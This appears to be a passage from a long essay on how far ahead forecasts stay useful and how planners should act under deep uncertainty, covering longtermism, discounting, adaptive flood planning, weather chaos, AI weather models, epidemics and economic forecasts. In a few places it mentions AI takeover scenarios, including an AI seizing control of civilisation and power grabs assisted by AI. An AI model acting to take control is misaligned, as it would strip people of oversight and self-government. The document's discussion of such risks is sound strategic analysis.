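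Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) describes a view, held by some people, that our influence on extinction can last but our other effects wash out. Greaves and MacAskill suggest that influence could also last if an AI system far more capable than humans took control of civilisation, or if a dictator handed power to one that shared his goals. The AI would not age and could copy itself, so its goals might last as long as civilisation does. This persistence is less certain than that of extinction, because it depends on how a society unlike any in history would behave.

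Their benchmark for near-term good is distributing bed nets against malaria, which saves about 0.025 lives per $100. They put the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 0.1% or more, and they estimate that $1 billion of well-aimed spending on AI safety would reduce that chance by at least a hundredth of its value. Even on the lowest of their three estimates of the number of future lives, $100 of this spending would do as much good as saving 100 lives. On the same population estimate, $100 spent on health systems to prevent pandemics would save about 0.02 lives, slightly fewer than bed nets.

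Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that their AI figures do not come from measurements. They calculate that if both percentages were 0.001%, the benefit would drop from 100 lives per $100 to 0.001, well below that of bed nets. They consider it unreasonable to set both percentages that low, but admit that this is contentious. With their larger population estimates, the argument can hold at much lower probabilities, but it then relies more on speculation about how many people will ever live.

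They also discuss whether we are clueless about the far future. Going shopping today rather than tomorrow may change who meets whom, and so who is born centuries later. Like Thorstad, they think such effects cancel out in expected value. They think work on AI safety is different because it has an intended effect, and it would be too pessimistic to consider it as likely to backfire as to succeed. Thorstad's example of the grant to OpenAI suggests that it is not always easy to judge whether such work will help or backfire.

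One objection is that a longtermist in the Middle Ages might have tried to help the future by spreading Christianity, perhaps by force, without ever thinking of the benefits of science, and that we may be missing something just as important. Greaves and MacAskill reply that a planner can set aside some probability for "all the other possibilities I haven't thought of" and still act reasonably on the rest. That may be so, but we still don't know how much to set aside.

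Proponents also argue that if we know too little to act well now, we could pay for research or save money for people who know more. Benjamin Franklin left £1,000 each to Boston and Philadelphia in 1790, most of it to be paid out after 100 years and the rest after 200. By 1990 the Boston fund held almost $5 million and the Philadelphia fund $2.3 million. Franklin only needed to predict that someone would still be there to spend the money sensibly, not what either city would need in 1990.

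All of this depends on giving distant welfare full weight. Greaves and MacAskill say that even a modest rate of pure time preference would defeat their argument. At 1% a year, a benefit 1,000 years away keeps only about 1/23,000 of its value. They report that almost all moral philosophers favour a rate of zero, but that only 38% of economists in a survey of discounting experts agreed. One can accept a zero rate without accepting Greaves and MacAskill's other conclusions. Greaves and Tarsney (2023), in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, observe that the standard case for longtermism covers only a small set of risks and choices.

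### Discounting as a rule of thumb

Planners rarely know a risk as precisely as 5% per step. If they cannot estimate the probabilities well, a simple discount might lead to fewer mistakes than an elaborate calculation. The philosopher Kian Mintz-Woo defends a limited version of this idea.

Mintz-Woo (2019), in *Principled Utility Discounting Under Risk*, starts from the fact that every model used to compare policies leaves things out. Some of the missing events, such as human extinction, would make the choice of policy irrelevant from then on. For example, a city considering a sea wall to prevent floods over the next two centuries might be destroyed by war or abandoned. A full calculation would have to value each of these futures, even though the wall would make no difference after either event. It is simpler to multiply the benefit in each year by the chance that no such event has happened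 by then. If the combined risk is 0.5% a year, the benefit in year 200 gets a weight of 37%.

Mintz-Woo concludes that Parfit and Cowen presented a false choice, because we can discount for probability and still end up with a yearly discount rate. But his rate is itself a probability, and it covers only the risks that the model omits, so no risk is counted twice. He also assumes that planners can put numbers on those risks. His defence therefore supports discounting as a convenient way to do the calculation that Parfit wanted.

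The objection has more force when planners' estimates are wrong. Suppose the agent with the 20-step project believes the risk is 2% per step when it is really 8%. It values the project at 2.0 units, although the true expected value is under 0.6, and wrongly gives up its 1 unit. With an extra discount of 0.95 per step, the estimate falls to 0.72 and the agent correctly refuses, because the "double counting" offsets its overconfidence. In *Heuristics for clueless agents*, Thorstad and Mogensen (2020) make a more general case for simple decision procedures when people cannot predict the long-term effects of a choice. They distinguish whether the procedure is rational from whether the choice it produces is rational.

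Parfit answered that arguments of this kind can justify a discount rate only as "a crude rule of thumb", and that the rule would often be wrong. The overconfident agent could get the same result by raising its estimate of the risk from 2% to 6.9%. It would then know what the correction was for, and could remove it once it learned the true risk. An agent that simply valued later rewards less would keep discounting them even when it had no doubts left.

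A rule of thumb also needs evidence that it works. *Why expect “heuristics” to be robust to unknown unknowns?*, a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, questions whether rules that succeed on a local scale will also succeed over very long periods. An agent might test a discount factor of 0.95 per step on hundreds of 20-step projects and find that the rule improves its choices. At 400 steps, the same rule would divide the value of every outcome by about 800 million, and the tests would not show whether that was even roughly right.

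## The case for setting the horizon question by question

A planner who ignored everything more than ten years away would throw out a useful forecast of a country's population in 2050, but might take seriously a forecast of rain on a particular day nine years from now. Moving the cut-off only changes which mistakes the planner makes. A yearly discount rate reduces the weight of forecasts gradually, but it has the same fault because it treats every question alike. People who hold a third position therefore reject any single horizon or rate. They would work out how far ahead they can predict on each question, use forecasts up to that point, and keep room to change course on everything else.

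Advocates of setting the horizon question by question can agree with Parfit that every prediction should get its own probability, and with Thorstad that many long-range forecasts are too noisy to be much use. They add mostly practical advice on how to identify the predictable questions and how to act when no useful forecast is available.

### Moderate Meliorism

Tetlock and colleagues contrast Radical Skepticism with a view they call Moderate Meliorism, which holds that complex societies are less sensitive to small events than sceptics suppose. Stabilising forces often push a system back after a disturbance, which creates "pockets of predictability". A government that wants nuclear weapons, for instance, may face sanctions and threats or be offered an ally's protection, and most governments that could build a bomb have not. How long a pocket lasts depends on outside shocks, but Meliorists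 think even these are often partly predictable. Forecasting accuracy therefore depends on the period, the question and the forecaster, and only testing can show how far each pocket extends.

The same paper compares political forecasters to structural engineers. An engineer cannot say when a house will slide down a hill, but can estimate how quickly the risk rises with the slope, the soil and the depth of the foundations. Meliorists hope specialists can make similar estimates for wars and borders, though they admit that an undiscovered fault line can ruin anyone's forecast.

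*Superforecasting* (2015), by Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner, advises forecasters to practise triage, spending their effort on the questions where it is most likely to improve their forecasts. Some questions are too hard, such as who will be the American president in 25 years, and others are too easy to need an expert, such as whether Iceland will build a nuclear bomb. For their own long-range tests, Tetlock's team looked for a "Goldilocks zone" between the two, choosing slow-moving matters where change happened in roughly 5% to 25% of cases over 25 years.

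The team asks sceptics to bet on their view, and wants Meliorists to do the same because they can blame their failures on untrained forecasters or an immature science. Sceptics might predict that experts' advantage beyond five years will be zero, give or take 0.1 (in standard deviations), and Meliorists that it will be 0.2, give or take 0.15. If both predictions follow a bell curve, a measured advantage of 0.4 would be about 800 times as likely on the Meliorists' view. A measured advantage of zero would be only about four times as likely on the sceptics' view, so sceptics would need several such results to win the argument.

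Planners can't wait 25 years to learn whether a forecast was accurate. The team suggests some earlier signs of how long accuracy will last on a given question, though these remain hypotheses. Accuracy may last longer where forecasters already do well at short range, and may fade faster where history nearly went another way or the base rate is unstable.

### Acting without trusted probabilities

Many important questions will fall outside the pockets of predictability. *How to think about an uncertain future*, an essay by a critic of longtermist methods, argues that expected-value calculations work well for comparing health charities backed by good evidence, but are often the wrong tool when the probabilities are guesses. Policy analysts call having only guesses at the probabilities deep uncertainty. Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, developed a method for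 it called robust decision making.

The analysts start with the available strategies rather than a forecast. They build a computer model and test each strategy under hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions about factors such as rainfall, population and prices. Then they look for what the failures have in common. A city's water plan might fail mainly when rainfall drops sharply and the population also grows quickly. The planners can then discuss whether that combination is plausible enough to worry about, change the plan to cope with it, and run everything again. They use probabilities only late in the process, to answer a fairly narrow question. In later versions of the method, a computer also searches for new strategies. *On Considering Robustness in the Search Phase of Robust Decision Making* (Bartholomew and Kwakkel, 2020) compares three ways of running that search.

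The planners still need a rule for choosing, and many users of the method favour robust satisficing. Under this rule, the planner decides what outcome would be good enough and then picks the option that achieves it in the widest range of circumstances (Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso, 2011, *What Makes A Good Decision?*).

Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, examine two challenges to this rule. One is that it may depend on probabilities after all, because counting scenarios treats them as equally likely, whether or not anyone intended that. For example, a city might compare a reservoir with a water-recycling plant in ten scenarios, six wet and four dry. The reservoir is good enough in all six wet scenarios and in none of the dry ones. The plant is good enough in all four dry scenarios and in four of the wet ones, but costs too much in the other two. The plant wins by eight to six.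 If the analysts had happened to divide the wet futures four times as finely, giving 24 wet scenarios and four dry ones, the reservoir would have won by 24 to 20.

The other challenge is to explain why planners should settle for "good enough" instead of looking for the option that does best once robustness is taken into account. Mogensen and Thorstad draw possible justifications from decision theory and voting theory, and use them to choose between versions of the rule.

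A related rule picks the option with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is the gap between what an option achieves in some future and what the best option would have achieved there. Suppose option A is worth 10 in the first future and nothing in the second, while option B is worth 5 in the first and 6 in the second. The largest regret is 6 with A and 5 with B, so the rule selects B. But A has the higher expected value whenever the first future is more than about 55% likely. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), an interview with the philosopher about when AI will match human abilities, lists minimising regret instead of maximising impact among the mistakes planners make. That seems right if planners have even a rough idea of the odds, but much less clear if they have none.

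### How London plans for the sea

Planners can also choose actions in stages. An adaptive pathway sets out a sequence of possible actions and the conditions under which each will stop being adequate. Planners pick signposts, which are measurements they use to decide when to move to the next action.

The Thames Estuary 2100 plan, which England's Environment Agency published in 2012, is a well-known example. The Thames Barrier has protected London from tidal floods since 1982, but nobody knows how fast the sea will rise later this century. The planners first worked out how much extra water each possible defence could handle. They planned for a rise of about 90 cm by 2100, and checked that they could adapt the plan if extreme water levels rose by as much as 2.7 metres.

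For the early decades, the plan relies on maintaining and raising the existing defences. It postpones the choice between improving the present barrier and building a new one, and calls for local authorities to protect the land that future defences may need. The agency monitors ten indicators, including sea level, the condition of the defences and the growth of the city, and reviews the plan regularly. After its first ten-year review, it brought forward the deadline for raising the walls upstream of the barrier from 2065 to 2050. It now intends to choose the long-term option by 2040 and have it working by 2070.

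The thirty years between that choice and its completion limit how adaptive the plan can be. If a barrier would stop being adequate after another 60 cm of sea-level rise, and the sea rises by 1 cm a year, the government has to commit to a new one when the rise reaches 30 cm. At 2 cm a year, it would have to commit immediately. A signpost therefore replaces a forecast to 2100 with a shorter forecast of how quickly conditions will change during construction.

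### The value of waiting

Waiting can also improve the work. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord writes that we are "nearsighted with respect to time". Someone might spend a decade on one danger from AI and then find that another danger mattered more, or that mainstream researchers would have solved the problem anyway. He thought it quite plausible that specific research done now would have less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

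Other kinds of work are more valuable when done early. Correcting a movement's direction sooner prevents more wasted effort. Training is useful over more of a person's career, and recruits can recruit others. Ord guessed that an early hour of movement building could well produce a hundred hours of later work. Some research also benefits from an early start because it has many stages that must be done in order, though he was least sure how much this matters.

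Say a foundation can pay for ten years of research on a disaster with five equally likely causes, and research helps only if it addresses the right one. Researchers who start now have to guess, so on average two of their ten years will be useful. In fifteen years they expect to have an 80% chance of identifying the cause, which would make eight years useful. If q is the chance that the disaster comes too soon for the later work to help, waiting yields

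8 × (1 − q)

useful years. This is better than starting now (assuming that the early work would always be in time) unless q is above 75%. With q at 20%, waiting yields 6.4 useful years. The foundation could do better still by spending the money on training today, if each year of funding produced two years of later research. That would yield 12.8.

The answer changes if the research needs ten stages that each take a year and must be done in order. If the disaster is due in year 20, a team that starts in year 15 will have finished only five of them by then, however many people it hires.

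Ord recommended more work on direction, training and growth for a decade, then a greater focus on specific risks. On his schedule, that decade ended in 2024. There is some sign that later work on those risks is better aimed. Holden Karnofsky, who works at the AI company Anthropic, told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that AI safety used to consist largely of theorising with little feedback, but now offers many concrete projects to people with all sorts of skills.

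### What AI strategists leave for later

Karnofsky had earlier proposed "nearcasting", a way to work on AI strategy without predicting the world decades ahead. The strategist assumes that AI will soon transform a world otherwise much like today's, and asks what people should do. In Karnofsky's example, a company called Magma expects to be able to build an AI system that could do this within about a year, and can delay it by 6 to 24 months for safety without a careless competitor overtaking it. The strategist can then discuss what Magma should test and when it should release the system, instead of what some unknown organisation should do in 2050.

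Karnofsky thought this scenario was worth planning for, though he did not claim it was the most likely one. His reasons were that an early arrival would leave the least time to react, and that strategists could repeat the exercise as the world changed and learn from how their answers shifted.

Ord's *Broad Timelines* (March 2026) gives a reason not to rely on nearcasts alone. His median date for transformative AI is 2038, and his 80% range runs from 3 years to 100 years ahead. By 2035, the leading companies and the balance between the United States and China in computer chips could have changed, and there could be mass unemployment. He therefore wants strategists to prepare for an early arrival but to be less keen on plans that depend on the details of today's world. He also thinks people working on AI risk undervalue slow projects. A book takes about five years to have an impact, and he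 sees a 1 in 5 chance that transformative AI will arrive before then, so the book keeps 80% of its expected value.

A more radical suggestion is to work only on controlling AI and leave every other problem to future AI systems. Forethought, a research organisation, considered this in 2025 and accepted part of it. If AI will soon speed up drug discovery, there is less point in searching for drugs by hand now. But some problems, such as an attempt to seize power with AI's help, may arise before AI can help solve them. Treaties and training also take years, and officials may not be allowed to use the best systems when they need them. Forethought judged that work on the concentration of power could not wait, though most preparation for nanotechnology could.

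*Which questions can't we punt?*, a later strategy memo, turns this into a research agenda. It concentrates on the period before humanity's capacity for strategic research grows to a hundred times today's level. Its guess is that this will take about five years, though it could take as few as 1.5 or as many as 15. It recommends at most a quick first look at questions that belong to a later period, such as how to divide up galaxies.

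In the discussion beneath the memo, one reader objected that this future help is itself uncertain. Let p be the chance that AI will later do so much work on a topic that today's work becomes worthless. If a topic of importance v has already received w years of work, and each further year adds less in proportion to that total, another year is worth about

(1 − p) × v/w

A planner who makes this equal across topics will give each one work in proportion to (1 − p)v, where p is the chance of later AI help and v is the topic's importance. A topic with a 50% chance of later help should get half as much work as an equally important topic with none, and a topic with a 90% chance should get a tenth as much. The reader doubted that p could often exceed 90%. One of the memo's defenders thought it could, and added that present work might make the most difference in the worlds without AI help. On either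 view, the planner does less work now on topics where later help is more likely, but still does some.

### Choices that nobody can reverse

Adaptive plans depend on being able to correct mistakes. London can usually raise a wall it has built too low, but if a company releases an AI system that takes control, the first clear signpost may be the disaster itself. The same problem arises with institutions or values that might become permanent.

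Defenders of the third position can reply that such choices are the ones to identify early. The memo recommends that strategists look for actions that will be hard to reverse, and Forethought suggests a temporary agreement not to send space-settling probes beyond the Solar System until people have had time to think. But keeping an option open means giving something up. Suppose a town can sell riverside land for £10 million but would have to spend an extra £80 million if it later needed the land for a flood barrier. Ignoring interest, it should keep the land if the chance of needing it is above 12.5%. To decide, the town needs at least a rough forecast of that chance.

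Waiting closes options in other cases too. Forethought gives the example of the United States and China agreeing, before either knows who will lead in AI, that the winner will share the benefits. Each might prefer a guaranteed 20% of future power to a 20% chance of all of it, but once one side has won, it has no reason to sign. Ord similarly argues that uncertainty about AI timing is unlikely to clear up until the events are upon us, when only the bluntest responses will be left. Planners facing such deadlines have to act on the forecasts they have, even well outside any pocket of predictability.

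## How fast forecasts lose skill in weather, climate and other natural systems

Planners who choose a separate time horizon for each question need to know how far ahead each kind of forecast remains useful. Weather is the best-measured case, because forecasters make predictions every day and soon learn whether they were right.

In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially at a rate λ, the Lyapunov exponent, so the forecast horizon is ln(a/e₀)/λ, where e₀ is the starting error and a is the largest error the user can tolerate. If errors double every two days, making measurements a thousand times more accurate extends the horizon by only about twenty days, and accepting twice the error adds only two. But the formula sets no upper limit, so forecasters with good enough measurements could in principle reach any horizon.

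### Lorenz's stricter limit

The meteorologist Edward Lorenz's well-known 1963 model of chaos, a simple one, behaves this way. In *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion* (1969), Lorenz was more pessimistic. He proposed that two nearly identical states of some fluids will become as different as two randomly chosen states within a finite time, and that reducing the initial difference cannot lengthen this time.

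The reason is that small things become unpredictable faster than large ones. Errors in forecasting a low-pressure system double about every three days, errors in the clouds inside it double faster, and errors in the eddies inside the clouds double faster still. Errors in the eddies soon spoil the forecast of the clouds, which in turn spoils the forecast of the whole system. Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, gives a simple calculation. Suppose a computer model divides the atmosphere into boxes and forecasts accurately for seven days. Halving the size of the boxes adds 3.5 days, because errors at the newly visible scale grow twice as fast. The next halving adds 1.75 days, and so on:

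7 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …) = 14 days

Even infinitely small boxes would only double the original horizon.

Lorenz's model limited forecasts to about an hour for individual cumulus clouds, a few days for ordinary weather systems and a few weeks for the largest patterns. This finite limit requires small motions to contain enough energy. Errors at a given scale grow roughly as fast as eddies of that size turn over, so measuring eddies half as large extends the forecast by a time roughly proportional to their turnover time. Let k be the number of waves that fit into a fixed distance. If the energy at each k falls in proportion to k^(−5/3), halving an eddy's size cuts its turnover time to 63%, and the gains from repeated halving add up to about 2.7 times the first gain. If the energy falls as k^(−3), eddies of every size take equally long to turn over, so each halving adds the same amount of time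 and the forecast horizon has no limit.

In the real atmosphere, energy falls steeply with decreasing scale among large weather systems and more gently below about 400 km. According to *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows* (Rotunno and Snyder, 2008), the main objection to Lorenz's model is that he used equations for two-dimensional flow but emphasised results with the gentler decline, even for large systems. Durran and Gingrich (2014) add that small errors in the large scales may often spoil a forecast before errors from the smallest scales have spread to larger ones.

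### Two weeks, and a day per decade

Lorenz (1975) pointed out that, in theory, predictability must eventually decay, but the theory can't be used to work out how fast. Researchers have therefore estimated the rate by running computer models twice from slightly different starting points. The usual estimate of a two-week limit on weather prediction comes from a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, who found that errors doubled every five days in an early model of the atmosphere.

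Modern models give a similar limit, though their errors grow faster. *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* (Zhang and colleagues, 2019) puts the practical limit at about 10 days for the regions between the tropics and the poles, and finds that cutting the starting error tenfold would add up to five days. By the formula above, that implies a doubling time of about a day and a half. The formula also implies that a second tenfold cut would add another five days, but Zhang and colleagues think the atmosphere itself sets the limit. *Reply to “Comments on ‘What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?’”* (2020), by members of the same team, describes five days as the most that forecasters could gain, even with a nearly perfect model.

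Forecasts have been steadily approaching this limit. In *The quiet revolution of numerical weather prediction*, Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet (2015) found that forecasts three to ten days ahead had improved by about one day per decade, so a six-day forecast was as good as a five-day forecast had been ten years earlier. Lorenz (1982) had estimated that ten-day forecasts could become at least as good as the seven-day forecasts of his time, which would take about thirty years at that pace. Gaining the remaining four or five days needed to reach the limit would take until around the 2060s, if progress doesn't slow as forecasts get closer to it.

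### Tuning an AI model on the known outcome

Since about 2022, researchers have had a new way to test the limit: AI weather models trained on roughly forty years of reconstructed global weather. A typical model takes the current state of the atmosphere, predicts the state 6 to 24 hours later, then uses that prediction as the next starting point. The best ones outperform physics-based models on many measures up to about ten days ahead. Researchers can also use AI models to calculate how every number in the starting state affects the final error.

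In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) ran GraphCast, a Google DeepMind weather model, from 732 starting times in 2020 and compared each forecast with what happened. They then altered the starting state slightly to reduce the error, and repeated this many times while gradually extending the forecast to 14 days. Ten days ahead, the adjusted forecasts had 86% less error than the originals on average, and the least improved one had 77% less.

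For 61 of the starting times, the tuning was extended to 32 days. Forecasters usually call a forecast useful if its departures from the seasonal average correlate with the observed departures at 0.6 or higher. By this standard, the tuned forecasts of large-scale pressure patterns were useful for 27.5 days, and they still had some detectable skill at 33 days. The changes to the starting states were about as large as the usual errors in measuring the atmosphere.

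Nobody could have made these forecasts in advance, because the tuning required knowing the outcome. The experiment shows that GraphCast can follow the real weather for about a month from some starting states fairly close to the measured ones. Vonich and Hakim thought the most natural explanation was that large weather patterns are predictable that far ahead, and that small-scale errors affect them only weakly. But the tuning could also have been compensating for faults in GraphCast. The tuned starting states reduced the error four days ahead by 62% in GraphCast, but by only 21% in Pangu-Weather, a model from Huawei. Pangu-Weather uses only part of the tuned information, which may explain some of the difference.

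In November 2026, Vonich and Hakim reported a more direct test in *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*. They left the starting states alone and instead tuned GraphCast itself, separately for each of 36 starting dates. Adding about 90,000 adjustable numbers, about 0.25% of the model's size, cut the ten-day error by 86%, roughly as much as tuning the starting states. If either repair works equally well, we can't tell from the improvement whether the original forecast failed because of bad measurements or a bad model.

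Vonich and Hakim then tuned both the starting state and the model, but accepted a change to the starting state only if it improved forecasts from both GraphCast and Pangu-Weather. The new starting states reduced GraphCast's error over ten days by 31%, compared with 79% without the Pangu-Weather check. The reduction in Pangu-Weather's error rose from 14% to 21%. Much of the original gain therefore seems to have come from corrections that suited GraphCast alone. Allowing a different model correction for each day made the fit closer still, but also increased the risk of overfitting to the known outcome. Vonich and Hakim acknowledge that this makes it less certain that their 30-day result reveals a longer limit in the atmosphere itself.

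### AI models without the butterfly effect

Another group of studies tests whether AI models reproduce the rapid growth of tiny errors that Lorenz described. In *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, Selz and Craig (2026) ran six AI models and a physics-based one from nearly identical starting states, with differences as small as 0.1% of today's measurement uncertainty. In the physics-based model, cutting the uncertainty to a tenth extended the forecast horizon steadily, as the formula predicts. Further cuts extended it less and less, and it levelled off at 12 to 13 days.

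None of the AI models reproduced this behaviour consistently. In some of them, including Pangu-Weather, each tenfold cut in the initial error kept adding the same amount of time, as if forecasts could extend indefinitely. Others appeared to have a limit, but it came from rounding errors and other numerical noise. In two of these models, the noise disappeared when Selz and Craig used a different kind of processor. The experiments used only one starting date and compared the AI models with another computer model, not with the atmosphere.

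Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, trace the missing butterfly effect to training data that omit small and fast motions. They first tested this on a simplified system with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. A network trained only on widely spaced values of the slow variables predicted them well, but tiny errors grew slowly in its forecasts. A network trained on all the data reproduced the system's rapid error growth, but its forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse.

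They found a similar trade-off in Pangu-Weather, which has versions with different time steps. The version with 24-hour steps gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days. The version with one-hour steps did so for only 2.0 days, but tiny errors in it grew much more like those in a physics-based model. It also takes 24 times as many steps, so some of its loss of skill may come from other kinds of accumulated mistakes. Hassanzadeh and colleagues conclude that AI models learn the average influence of small motions on large ones, but not the fast-growing errors of the small motions.

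This would explain why the models forecast so well, but it also makes their behaviour weak evidence about the atmosphere's own limit. A model trained without examples of the fast errors will make the weather look predictable for longer. Newer AI models that produce a range of possible forecasts don't settle the question. Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, tested four of them and found that errors spread to larger scales as expected. But in three of the four, the small-scale errors were near their maximum from the start, so the test could not show how tiny errors grow in those models. The fourth started with much smaller errors and did not produce the rapid growth.

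Running the models for longer doesn't solve the problem either. In *Long-Rollout Stability in AI Weather Models*, Lehmann, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026) ran eight models for a simulated year and found that many became unstable, while the stable ones tended to remove small-scale noise. Two weeks remains the better-supported estimate of the limit, though the evidence comes mostly from physics-based simulations. In practice, forecasts of daily weather are still useful only to about ten days.

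### Epidemics and ecosystems

Epidemics are hard to forecast for a different reason, which is that errors in the estimated growth rate compound. Suppose a health department knows exactly how many people are infected today, but not whether infections will grow by 10% or 20% a week. The higher forecast is 1.4 times the lower one after four weeks and 2.8 times after twelve. Counting today's infections more carefully would not narrow that gap. The growth rate can also change when a new variant appears or when people start to avoid one another, perhaps because they have seen the forecast.

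The COVID-19 pandemic provided an unusually large test of forecasting. In the United States, research groups sent weekly forecasts to a shared Forecast Hub, which combined them. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality in the United States* (Cramer et al., 2022) compared 27 of the models. About two-thirds were more accurate than a simple baseline. Errors were three to five times as large for forecasts 20 weeks ahead as for those one week ahead.

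Forecasts of COVID-19 cases were less reliable when cases were rising, which is when they mattered most. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez et al., 2024) examined 9.7 million forecasts made one to four weeks ahead. During the growth phases of three large waves, ranges that should have contained the true number 95% of the time did so less than half the time. In a European hub that collected similar forecasts, case forecasts became less accurate the further ahead they were made, up to four weeks, but forecasts of deaths did not. Deaths usually follow infections by several weeks, so many of the people who will die within the next month are already infected.

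Ecologists have fewer long records to work with. In *The ecological forecast horizon, and examples of its uses and determinants*, Petchey and colleagues (2015) propose that ecologists report how far ahead a forecast stays above a stated standard of accuracy. This forecast horizon depends on the standard as well as the species. A fishing fleet might need to know next year's catch to within 10%, while a conservation agency may only need to know whether the population will survive. Petchey and colleagues also apply the idea to distance in space, since a model of one lake may fail in another lake even if it still works for the first lake the following year.

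Case studies show that how far ahead an ecosystem can be forecast depends on random births and deaths, changes in the environment and evolution, among other things. But ecosystems can be chaotic even without outside disturbance. Benincà and colleagues kept plankton from the Baltic Sea in a laboratory tank under constant conditions for more than six years (*Chaos in a long-term experiment with a plankton community*, 2008). Species numbers still rose and fell irregularly, and were predictable only 15 to 30 days ahead.

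### Planets

The orbits of the planets are chaotic too, but errors grow very slowly. The astronomer Jacques Laskar found in 1989 that errors in the positions of the inner planets grow roughly tenfold every ten million years. An error of 15 metres in the Earth's position today would grow to about 150 metres in 10 million years, and to 150 million km, the distance from the Earth to the Sun, in 100 million years. Measuring the Earth's position a thousand times more accurately extends the forecast by about 30 million years, compared with about twenty days in the weather example.

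In *Strong chaos induced by close encounters with Ceres and Vesta* (2011), Laskar and colleagues showed that Ceres and Vesta, two large asteroids, have such chaotic orbits that their pull makes the exact shape of the Earth's orbit impossible to calculate more than 60 million years from the present.

Astronomers can estimate the chance that Mercury will still be in a safe orbit in three billion years, even though nobody can know where it will be by then. Laskar and Gastineau (2009) simulated the next five billion years 2,501 times, moving Mercury's starting position by less than a millimetre from one run to the next. In about 1% of the runs, Mercury's orbit became so elongated that it could hit Venus or the Sun.

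### Why climate averages stay predictable

No one can forecast the temperature in London on 15 July next year, but it will very probably be higher than on 15 January. The Earth's tilt causes this seasonal difference, so forecasters can predict it without following each weather system. The same applies to the rise in global average temperature caused by greenhouse gases.

A forecast of whether the world will be warmer is much more reliable over thirty years than over one, provided that emissions continue to cause warming at the same rate. Suppose the world warms by 0.2 °C per decade, and natural variation moves each year's average up or down by about 0.1 °C. Natural variation alone then typically makes two years differ by about 0.14 °C. The expected warming from one year to the next is only 0.02 °C, so the chance that next year will be warmer than this year is about 56%. Over thirty years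 the expected warming is 0.6 °C, more than four times the typical natural difference, so the chance that the later year will be warmer is almost 100%.

Hausfather and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, checked 17 projections published between 1970 and 2007. Ten matched the observed warming. The others could have missed because their models responded wrongly to greenhouse gases or because they assumed the wrong emissions. To separate these causes, the researchers compared warming per unit of extra heating instead of per year, and found that 14 matched. For instance, a well-known 1988 projection predicted about 50% too much warming, largely because it overestimated future levels of methane and ozone-damaging chemicals. The 17 projections cover overlapping periods of the same warming trend, so they amount to far fewer than 17 independent tests.

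A later check on sea level shows how a total can be more accurate than its parts. In *Evaluating IPCC Projections of Global Sea-Level Change From the Pre-Satellite Era*, Törnqvist and colleagues (2025) examined a 1996 projection by the United Nations' climate panel. The panel projected a rise of almost 8 cm over the next thirty years, and the actual rise was about 9 cm. But it underestimated the contribution of melting ice sheets by more than 2 cm, which overestimates elsewhere partly offset. The same mistake would matter more if ice sheets contribute a larger share of the rise in future.

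These limits are approximate, and they depend on how much error the user can accept.

| What is forecast | Approximate limit | Main cause of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Individual cumulus clouds | An hour | Errors grow very fast at small scales |
| Daily weather outside the tropics | 10 days now, perhaps two weeks at best | Measurement errors grow, and small-scale errors spread to larger scales |
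| COVID-19 cases | One to four weeks, less when a wave is growing | Unknown growth rate, new variants and changes in behaviour |
| Plankton in a laboratory tank | 15 to 30 days | Chaotic interactions between species |
| Exact shape of the Earth's orbit | 60 million years | Slow chaos and the pull of large asteroids |
| Global average temperature | Several decades, if emissions are known | Uncertain emissions and the climate's response to them |

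## How fast forecasts lose skill in economies, populations and technology

Economists who forecast quarterly growth get four results a year, so two decades of forecasts provide only about 80 tests, many from the same few booms and recessions. Estimates of how far ahead anyone can predict an economy, a population or a technology are therefore rougher than those for weather.

### Growth and inflation a few quarters ahead

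Breitung and Knüppel test for the predictability limit using only forecasts and outcomes. One test compares the forecasts' squared errors with the variance of the outcomes. The other only checks whether outcomes tended to be higher when forecasts were higher, so forecasters who are always a point too optimistic can still pass. They apply each test at longer and longer horizons until it finds no sign of skill.

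They used a survey of professional forecasters in eight large economies from 1996 to 2016. The median limit for quarterly GDP growth was 1.5 quarters on the stricter test and two on the other. Italy and France were the only countries where either test found skill beyond three quarters. Among the earlier studies they cite, Galbraith and Tkacz put the limit at about one quarter for quarterly growth and four quarters for growth over a year. Isiklar and Lahiri found some skill in forecasts of annual growth up to six quarters ahead.

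Forecasters can predict yearly growth further ahead than quarterly growth partly because some of the year's quarters have already happened. Suppose quarterly growth is completely unpredictable, but forecasters know the current quarter's figure. They then know three of the four quarters in the year ending next quarter, so they can explain 75% of the variance in that year's growth. The share falls to 50% at two quarters ahead, 25% at three and zero at four.

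The same arithmetic accounts for most of the skill in inflation forecasts, because the survey asks about the change in prices over a year. The median limit was three quarters, which forecasters could have reached by knowing this quarter's prices and assuming average inflation afterwards. In 2016 their longer-range forecasts of American inflation settled at about 2.3%, almost exactly the average for the period. Japan's limit rose to at least six quarters when Breitung and Knüppel included large changes in sales tax, which governments announce well in advance.

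These tests can miss weak skill. Breitung and Knüppel simulated a series with a quarter-to-quarter persistence of 0.42, their estimate for American GDP growth. By the ρ^(2h) formula, forecasts of such a series explain 18% of the variance one quarter ahead, 3% at two quarters and 0.1% at four. With 50 or 100 quarters of data, the tests detected skill all the way to four quarters ahead in only 1% to 3% of the simulations. This hardly matters for most planners, since a forecast that explains 0.1% of the variance is of little use.

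### Ranges for the next 25 years

Some planners have to look much further ahead, such as the US Social Security Administration, which projects several economic variables over 75 years. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts*, Lunsford and West (2024) asked whether simple methods can at least give such planners realistic ranges.

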